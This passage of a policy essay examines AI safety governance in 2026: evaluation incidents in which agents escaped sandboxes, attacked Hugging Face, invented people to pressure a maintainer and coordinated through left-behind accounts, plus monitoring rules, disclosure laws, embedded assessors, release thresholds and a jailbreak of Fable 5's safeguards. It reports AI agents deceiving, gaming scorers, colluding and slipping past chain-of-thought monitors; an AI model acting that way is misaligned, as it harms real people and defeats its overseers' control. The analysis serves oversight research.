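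Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It found no single cause in the training, and its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

AISI's exercise took place in the same month and comprised 122 runs of seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, and Sol did so in one. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Some prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.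 Improvised cooperation between agents is therefore not limited to OpenAI's research model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Unknown software flaws | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Runs that acted against real targets | About 700 | 7 | 10 |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later search | AISI's security team |
| Time until the tester knew | 9 days | Up to 7 months | Up to 3 days |

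Anthropic's first search found misbehaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, while the rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise was about one in five. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure combines different models and many tasks, but a developer who knew only that figure would have been badly unprepared for the rate in AISI's exercise.

### New rules for tests and internal use

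Testing a pressure vessel with water instead of gas limits the damage if it bursts, because water releases little energy. The AI evaluations had no such protection, since the testers had removed safeguards. METR's call for monitoring inside the company was more relevant to these incidents than its call for earlier testing, which would not have prevented them because the tests themselves caused the harm.

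OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

In its technical report, OpenAI also extends its alignment evaluations to models it uses only internally. It promises thresholds for intervening during training but gives no figures. It also does not say what result would bar a model from internal use, although it did set such a condition for Astra. According to an employee quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI has also taken an unreleased model out of internal use for more testing after problems arose during that use, which somewhat hindered its own work.

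Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to confirm, before they start, that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

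Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its internal use of models, which is close to the disclosure METR had asked for. An update in April 2026 described how the company monitors its internal coding agents, and a report in August gave more detail. But Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. An accurate report on internal use can still omit the place where the next incident happens, so it should also list any uses of a model that nobody is monitoring.

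### Poor security or poor prediction

One could read these incidents as failures of ordinary security. OpenAI had three warnings before the attack: one team's observations in May, the June alert and the July crash. It gave many agents the same login to a service that could reach the internet, and it left some of its riskiest runs unmonitored. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Engineers could have fixed these problems without knowing how models generalise, much as doctors made lithium acceptable by controlling the dose.

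The other reading is that the security was weak because the predictions behind it were wrong. People decide how much security to build by predicting what they will have to contain. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also not been clear to AISI that a model with alignment training needed an instruction not to deceive people. OpenAI likewise designed its controls for the threat as it then understood it.

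The security reading is more convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents misuse the package service, so they did not need to predict it. The evidence from the Claude incidents is more evenly balanced. Anthropic could have prevented them by checking a connection, but it had also audited Mythos 5 before release without learning how far the model would go.

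Even with better security, developers will still need to predict how their models will behave. The agents at OpenAI escaped through unknown flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested, and later models will probably be better at finding such flaws. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software around its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent had found the Hugging Face logins that the others used.

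Some security measures also depend on judging a model's behaviour correctly. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But those that review chains of thought afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

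## What transparency adds and what it cannot supply

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover and publish its own incidents, although neither company could fully explain its models' behaviour.

### Three kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" to mean three different things. Transparency about process means disclosing how a company trains, tests and monitors a model to keep it safe, and who decides on release. Transparency about evidence means publishing the test data behind the company's conclusions. Transparency of the model means that somebody can explain why it behaves as it does. A company can provide the first two by deciding to publish more, but for the third it would first have to discover why the model behaves as it does.

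Kutasov and colleagues described in detail how Anthropic trained its models not to blackmail, but they don't fully know why some kinds of training text worked better than others. Readers still wouldn't know why even if the researchers had published every training document.

GPT-6 Astra never misbehaved in OpenAI's honeypot test, but it sometimes did when AISI's exercise gave it a similar opportunity. If OpenAI and AISI released every transcript, outsiders could check both results but still wouldn't know why they differed. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't settle that question either, because researchers still disagree about how well they understand models that anyone can download.

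In some industries, good documentation comes close to explaining the product. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) presents aviation software as a model for AI. The main standard for aviation software requires traceability, so an auditor can follow a requirement to the code that implements it. An AI developer can trace a line of its constitution to the training examples meant to teach it, but generally can't identify the weights that implement it.

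### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The main rules for disclosure before or at release, as of December 2026, are these:

| Rule | For the public | For officials only | Outside check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report at release | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | None |
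| EU code of practice | Summaries, in some cases | Framework, report on each model | Independent evaluators |
| White House accord | Roadmap for safety controls | No dated commitment | Auditor, with no date to finish |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its guiding idea, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to report a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework.

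The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has almost the same list and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's list includes an explanation of the model's behaviour, so a developer can comply without having one.

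Both states require the public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York, the summaries will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must limit who sees them, and they will be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. From 2028, that office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, so these laws would not have entitled the public to a report on it.

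New York developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The text from the New York State Legislature limits the term to four cases:

- someone steals or tampers with the weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
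- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack, one of the most serious incidents so far, might not have been reportable. It injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only as deception. Lawyers could then dispute whether agents trying to fool an automatic scorer were deceiving OpenAI, and whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit this behavior", which would exempt the incident.

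In the EU, most disclosure goes to regulators rather than the public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold for a frontier model. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

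Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026, committing themselves to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines, which came later, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. These commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

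### How disclosure has worked

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a widely used measure by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release.

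Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies averaged 58 and three newcomers averaged 10, the overall average would be 47 even if none of the ten had changed. But the newcomers can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports. It concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry. That is a reason to have transparency laws, but the 2025 scores can't show whether SB 53 has helped because they date from before it took effect.

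*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait, society stays exposed. The law leaves developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check their claims. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still discuss how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that government is told enough about serious incidents.

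The advocacy group ARI criticizes the law's compliance checks more harshly in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right about the law's text, and is consistent with Singer and colleagues' list of what California still needs.

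Both states legally hold developers to their own published frameworks. This is a gain, because a company can no longer safely publish one policy and follow another, but it also rewards companies for promising little. Charnock and colleagues quote frameworks that provide for outside testing "as appropriate" (Anthropic and Google DeepMind) or "when available and feasible" (OpenAI). Such promises would be hard to break. In New York, the penalty for breaking a firmer promise is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue.

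Companies can also meet every formal requirement while avoiding the difficult questions. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, while safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. An AI company could similarly choose easy tests and publish all the results accurately.

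### Is the shortage of evidence or of verification?

An auditor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be wrong. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies have made few such claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI. The essay points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies do publish their scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those benchmarks. No company has made a set of public safety claims that covers all the important questions.

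OpenAI's promise not to accept a loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" is a fair example of what Cotra has in mind. An outside auditor who didn't know the limit could not catch the company breaking the promise.

Cotra therefore thinks that companies and outsiders most urgently need to produce much more and better evidence. Outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding inventive ways to test them, instead of checking off the steps of a company's safety case. They should publish as much of the data as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust them to get every difficult judgement right.

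More detailed publication would help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they read each other's papers and system cards, which rarely include enough practical detail to copy a method. Publication also involves outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster progress than a company's staff do. Publishing how an evaluation was done also helps expose bad evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

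Cotra admits that full openness isn't possible. The report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods, but the investigators did not share their code or the prompts they gave the AI agents that helped with the analysis. This omission is significant because the agents made mistakes, though other researchers could still repeat the general approach.

The argument is more convincing for claims about how a model will behave than for claims about process. An auditor with the right access can already check whether a company's monitors cover all of its training runs, and the answer matters. One reason Amodei has given for inviting assessors into Anthropic is to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Cotra also values such checks but worries about doing them in the wrong order. A company could pass an audit showing that its monitors run all day even if nobody knew whether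 the monitors would recognise the behaviour that matters.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, so they learn little about the companies that develop them. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

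METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model alone could not have found the flaw, because it was in the surrounding software, and fixing it didn't require a theory of how Claude works.

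Charnock and colleagues would have the assessors start with three subjects: how well a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned. The assessors would work continuously, because models, tools and permissions keep changing. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not bad news, and the assessors would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish its plans for acting on the recommendations.

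Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, and Altman has promised similar access at OpenAI. The pilots, METR's work at Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI, were much more modest. Each involved a few people working for a short time on a narrow set of questions.

### Secrets and security

Developers worry about losing commercial secrets, and an assessor working on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, separate rooms, checks on what leaves the premises, and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strict enough terms, an assessor might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

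Redactions in published documents are harder to police, because the public can't see what a company removed. New York's law offers a sensible partial solution. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check whether the developer made the redactions honestly.

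Security partly favours having evaluators work on site. Remote evaluators may need login details that let them examine a model's activations or even its weights, and anyone who steals those details gets the same access. Evaluators using a company computer on site don't need to take such details away with them. Publishing a flaw in a monitor is riskier, since it could help an attacker, or a future model that learns about the flaw from its training data. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the flaw before publication and keeping the report out of training data, although copies tend to spread online.

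Legal risk may discourage volunteers more than either of these. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that invites assessors in may create similar evidence against itself, while a competitor that refuses has no such report to hand over. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let developers withdraw before publication, as a way to reassure them. Such withdrawals could badly distort the public record. Suppose assessors find serious faults in 50 of 100 assessments, and the developers withdraw from 40 of those 50. Then 50 of the 60 published reports, or 83%, would be favourable, compared with 50% of all assessments.

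### Who evaluates the evaluators

The White House accord doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could accept a narrow brief, approve controls that it had helped design, and issue a report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would presumably benefit from stricter rules on who can act as an auditor, but the accord does leave these questions open.

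Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the developer. In a voluntary scheme, the developer decides which evaluators get access, what they may examine and whether to invite them back, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and people move between them, the companies and government. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives confidential reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the study is biased, but financial regulators impose waiting periods on departing inspectors partly because outsiders can't tell whether the prospect of a job influenced their work.

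Illinois has gone further than California. Its SB 315 requires large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, though the developer still hires the auditor. In New York, supporters of a second RAISE Act want the state to license independent auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Licensing would let the state, rather than the company being audited, decide who is competent. But it wouldn't give auditors better methods for judging whether a model is aligned, because there are no settled methods for doing so.

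Publishing evidence helps with dependence because it lets other researchers catch an evaluator who was too lenient. It also addresses the complaint that safety reports are too general to check. A company could truthfully say "We monitor our internal agents" with almost any level of protection in place. If it instead reports that its monitors cover 95% of agents' actions and catch 80% of planted misbehaviour in those actions, a reader can work out that the monitors would catch about 76% of such misbehaviour overall. The reader can also ask how the company planted the misbehaviour and compare the figure with a competitor's, and an assessor on site can try to reproduce it.

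### When the developer does not know

An embedded assessor can learn what a company's employees know. If none of them can predict how a model will act in an unfamiliar situation, the assessor can't find the answer in their files. The assessor can run more tests, but the model may recognise those as tests too.

A developer can still disclose what it doesn't know. New York's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so honestly admitting ignorance carries little legal risk. The admission also helps customers. A customer who learns that a developer can't predict how often an agent will misuse passwords can decide not to give it any. This restricts the conditions of use, as doctors did with lithium, and the customer only needs to know the limits of the developer's knowledge to do it.

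Disclosure also lets people compare results when no single organisation has all of them. Astra's perfect record on the honeypot is much less reassuring when read alongside AISI's published result.

Negligence law may turn published practices into obligations. American courts judge companies by whether they acted reasonably, which can require more than following custom. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. If one developer publishes a cheap way of sealing its test environments, a competitor that ignores it may have trouble persuading a court that it acted reasonably, even if no one can explain the model's behaviour.

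Disclosure rules could reward a company for not testing for risks. Both states require developers to summarize their assessments, but largely let them decide how thorough to be. A company that never tests for sabotage has no sabotage results to publish, and a competitor that does test may look worse. Evidence from outside investigators would reduce this advantage, because the company would no longer be the only one deciding what to examine.

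Shared records might also eventually supply some of the missing failure rates. Engineers have such rates for pressure vessels because someone collected records from many tanks. New York's annual reports could begin a similar record for AI, but the narrow definition of an incident would leave out most near misses, which are the most common source of early warnings. Records of AI incidents would also go out of date faster than those of gas tanks, which change little in ten years. A record of what agents did in 2026 may be of little use for estimating how often models with different abilities will fail a year later.

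## Deciding on release when the risk cannot be measured

After testing and disclosure, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. The first premise of the argument that developers cannot manage risks in advance is that they must put bounds on the likelihood and severity of the harm before deciding. Simple arithmetic shows how tight those bounds have to be.

Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in three months brings a benefit B, and that an early release might cause a disaster costing H, which three more months of work would prevent. On average, the early release is worthwhile only if the probability of the disaster is below

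p* = B / H

If B is $1 billion and H is $100 billion, p* is 1%. The developer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1%. Experts whose estimates range from 2% to 30% disagree widely, but they should all want to wait. Premise 1 is therefore true, but a loose bound on the probability is often enough, as it is with pressure vessels.

The requirement becomes much stricter as the possible harm grows. If H is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, p* falls to one in 100,000, and nobody has a method for showing that a frontier model's risk is below that. The company also receives much of B while other people bear most of H, so a company that counts only its own gains and losses will release too early.

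### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers rarely do this calculation. Most rely on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

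OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards for a model at this level. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the threshold, because the attack on Hugging Face had just happened. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. Still, OpenAI slowed down despite heavy commercial pressure, and before Astra had harmed anyone.

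A threshold of this kind requires little knowledge of a model's internals, but it depends on the developer having listed the right dangers, tests that detect the dangerous skill, and safeguards that are as strong as the developer believes. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer can act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says it is hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company applied filters and access controls anyway, so the exact answer mattered less.

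Thresholds written in words also need interpreting. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns significant help to expert teams in making new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic accepts that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such help, because they make people more productive in general. It decided that the threshold did not cover general productivity gains, judged the model to be below it, and said it would probably revise the wording. That interpretation is sensible, since a good search engine also makes a laboratory more productive. But Anthropic decided what its own threshold meant after seeing the test results, which weakens the threshold as a commitment.

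### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them. Under a simple threshold, a developer can proceed unless a test shows danger, but if a safety case is required, it has to wait until the argument is good enough. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework combined the two. According to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, if a model reached a critical level of capability, a company body had to find the safety case adequate before general release.

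How much a developer must understand about a model depends on which argument it makes for the model's safety. An argument that the model can't do something harmful requires good capability tests. An argument that the safeguards would stop the model or its users requires knowing how well the safeguards work, but not why the model behaves as it does. Only an argument that a capable model would not try to cause harm requires knowing how the model's training carries over to new situations. A developer that lacks this knowledge can still write a safety case for a model in a sealed environment, or for one whose answers pass through strong filters.

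The calculations in such a case can easily mislead. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, so 8.5% of the requests got past the model itself. Suppose, to invent the other figures, that a filter misses 5% of harmful answers and that account monitoring misses 20% of the people responsible. If the three layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past them all is

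0.085 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00085

or about one in 1,200. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the model may fool the filter and the monitors with the same disguise. In the worst case, every attack that beats the filter also beats the other two, and the share is 5%, nearly 60 times as high. A reader of the safety case should therefore look for evidence that the layers fail independently.

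The people who write a safety case usually also want to release the model. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on pretraining loss, because the promise has no concrete number to check. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on how to attack the safety cases for very capable models by the time anyone first uses those models.

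### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer published the most thorough criticism of these methods in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long warned that AI smarter than people could cause human extinction, but the three were giving only their own views. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and objected that the companies plan for the dangers they have identified as if there were no others. In these frameworks, no company estimates the chance that it has overlooked a dangerous capability, that its tests will miss one, or that its safeguards will fail, and no company says how much risk would be left.

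Collman and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind's wording about the protections it would apply to models "reaching" a critical level. They would write "assessed as reaching", because a test can miss a capability. They also point out that OpenAI allowed itself to investigate and overrule a test that wrongly showed danger, but had no way to notice one that wrongly showed safety.

Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that none of the dangers it left out posed a substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive models on the ground that nobody understood the danger well enough. A company that doesn't understand a danger can't know that it is small. A list of warning signs can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Someone might engineer a pathogen with a model that has deep practical knowledge of biology, or with one that knows less but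 learns new skills quickly or plans long projects well. A developer that tests only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two abilities.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates of risk, including guesses, as NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure. They expect outsiders to dispute the estimates, and consider that a large part of the reason to publish them.

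The best argument against putting a number on unidentified dangers is that no data would support it. Suppose four experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10. The average is about 2.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the last expert's estimate. A company that published 2.5% would be presenting one person's opinion as a measurement. It could do more good by isolating the model, adding safeguards and releasing it in steps, which are sensible whichever expert is right.

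Companies have also become more candid since 2025. Anthropic's current policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. In the document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that the model gets the highest possible scores on many of the company's most objective tests, so it has to rely more on trends and staff impressions. Anthropic found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it is not confident that it has found them all. It concluded that the model could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

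This answers the charge of false confidence better than it answers the request for numbers. Anthropic calls one of the risks "very low but not negligible". One reader may take that to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the harm is large enough, the first should oppose release and the second should support it. Companies could publish the full range of their experts' estimates, which would avoid the misleading average and give outsiders figures to dispute. Collman and colleagues don't meet their own standard either, since they call the likelihood of extinction-level disasters "very high" without giving a figure.

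### Releasing a model to a few

A developer that can't put a useful bound on the risk of wide release can begin with a small group of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the best-known recent case. Anthropic saw signs early in the model's training that it would be unusually capable, and for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give access only to selected organisations for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

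Anthropic's most cautious release decision so far was a judgement made outside its formal rules. The company says explicitly that none of the thresholds in its policy required it. The decision is more reassuring about the people who made it than about the rules.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it did not know what the effects of such a model would be, and the model turned out to be harmless. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had identified a specific danger. A limited release let defenders start repairing their software before attackers had a similar tool, and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards.

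On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted users, but has more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

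According to Anthropic, outsiders seeking rewards spent over 1,000 hours attacking these safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks many kinds of harmful help. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic was also no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. This wide safety margin made up for what Anthropic did not know, but it also sent researchers' harmless questions to the weaker model.

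The limited release contributed less of this evidence than one might expect. The partners had used Mythos Preview, a different model from Fable 5, and as defenders they had little reason to attack Anthropic's safeguards. The company had said in April that it would instead rely on its generally available models for its jailbreak reward programme and for tracking misuse. A trial among trusted users is good for learning how a model helps or fails them, but it reveals little about what criminals will try.

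### Three days after launch

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models.

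The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

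At the time, the companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would let officials treat that technique differently from a universal jailbreak, but they would still need to decide what score justifies a recall.

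The episode also showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. That makes a release less risky, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. Some problems also emerge only after release. At launch, Anthropic rated misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but in July the model acted against real people in AISI's exercise.

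Developers have kept using two levels of access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities in a similar way.

### What ten million clean tasks would show

Suppose users in a limited release complete 10 million independent tasks without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million. If general release brings 100 million similar tasks a day, a rate at that bound would still mean about 30 failures a day. This may be acceptable for a recoverable harm, such as a deleted file, because the developer will soon see some cases and can fix the cause. A limited release can supply the bound that premise 1 requires for harms of this kind.

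It cannot do so if a single failure would be irreversible. The developer then needs confidence that there will be no failure at all. Say it will accept a 1% chance of one or more failures during the next N tasks. The failure rate must then be no higher than about 0.01/N, and the number of clean tasks needed to show this is

3 ÷ (0.01 / N) = 300N

If N is the number of tasks in a year, the developer needs 300 years of use at the same volume without an incident, and would be running the risk throughout. For such harms, the developer has to rely on something other than a clean record, such as the model lacking the necessary knowledge or having no means of acting on it.

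The calculation also fails if use changes after wider release. Suppose one task in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed 1% of the time. Attacks alone would then cause 100 failures a day, a rate of one per million tasks, which is more than three times the supposed upper limit. None of these failures could have appeared among vetted users. The success rate would also rise once an attacker published a method that works.

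### Testing with the power to block

If companies gain from releasing models too early, someone else could make the decision. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes this for the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Amodei compares this with how aviation authorities certify aircraft.

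An outside authority would have more reason than the company to count harm to the rest of society, but it would not have better tests. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because engineers know how to estimate the chance of a failure. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing human control of an AI model, so an examiner would have to decide what result is good enough, using much the same benchmarks, simulations and attacks as the developer. The proposed power over release would also not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

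The order of 12 June was an early example of a government acting without settled rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and argues that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases in the industry. The company still supports a government power to block models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. This position suits Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wants strict rules to protect its dominance. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, and Anthropic was the first company to lose a product to the kind of power it supports.

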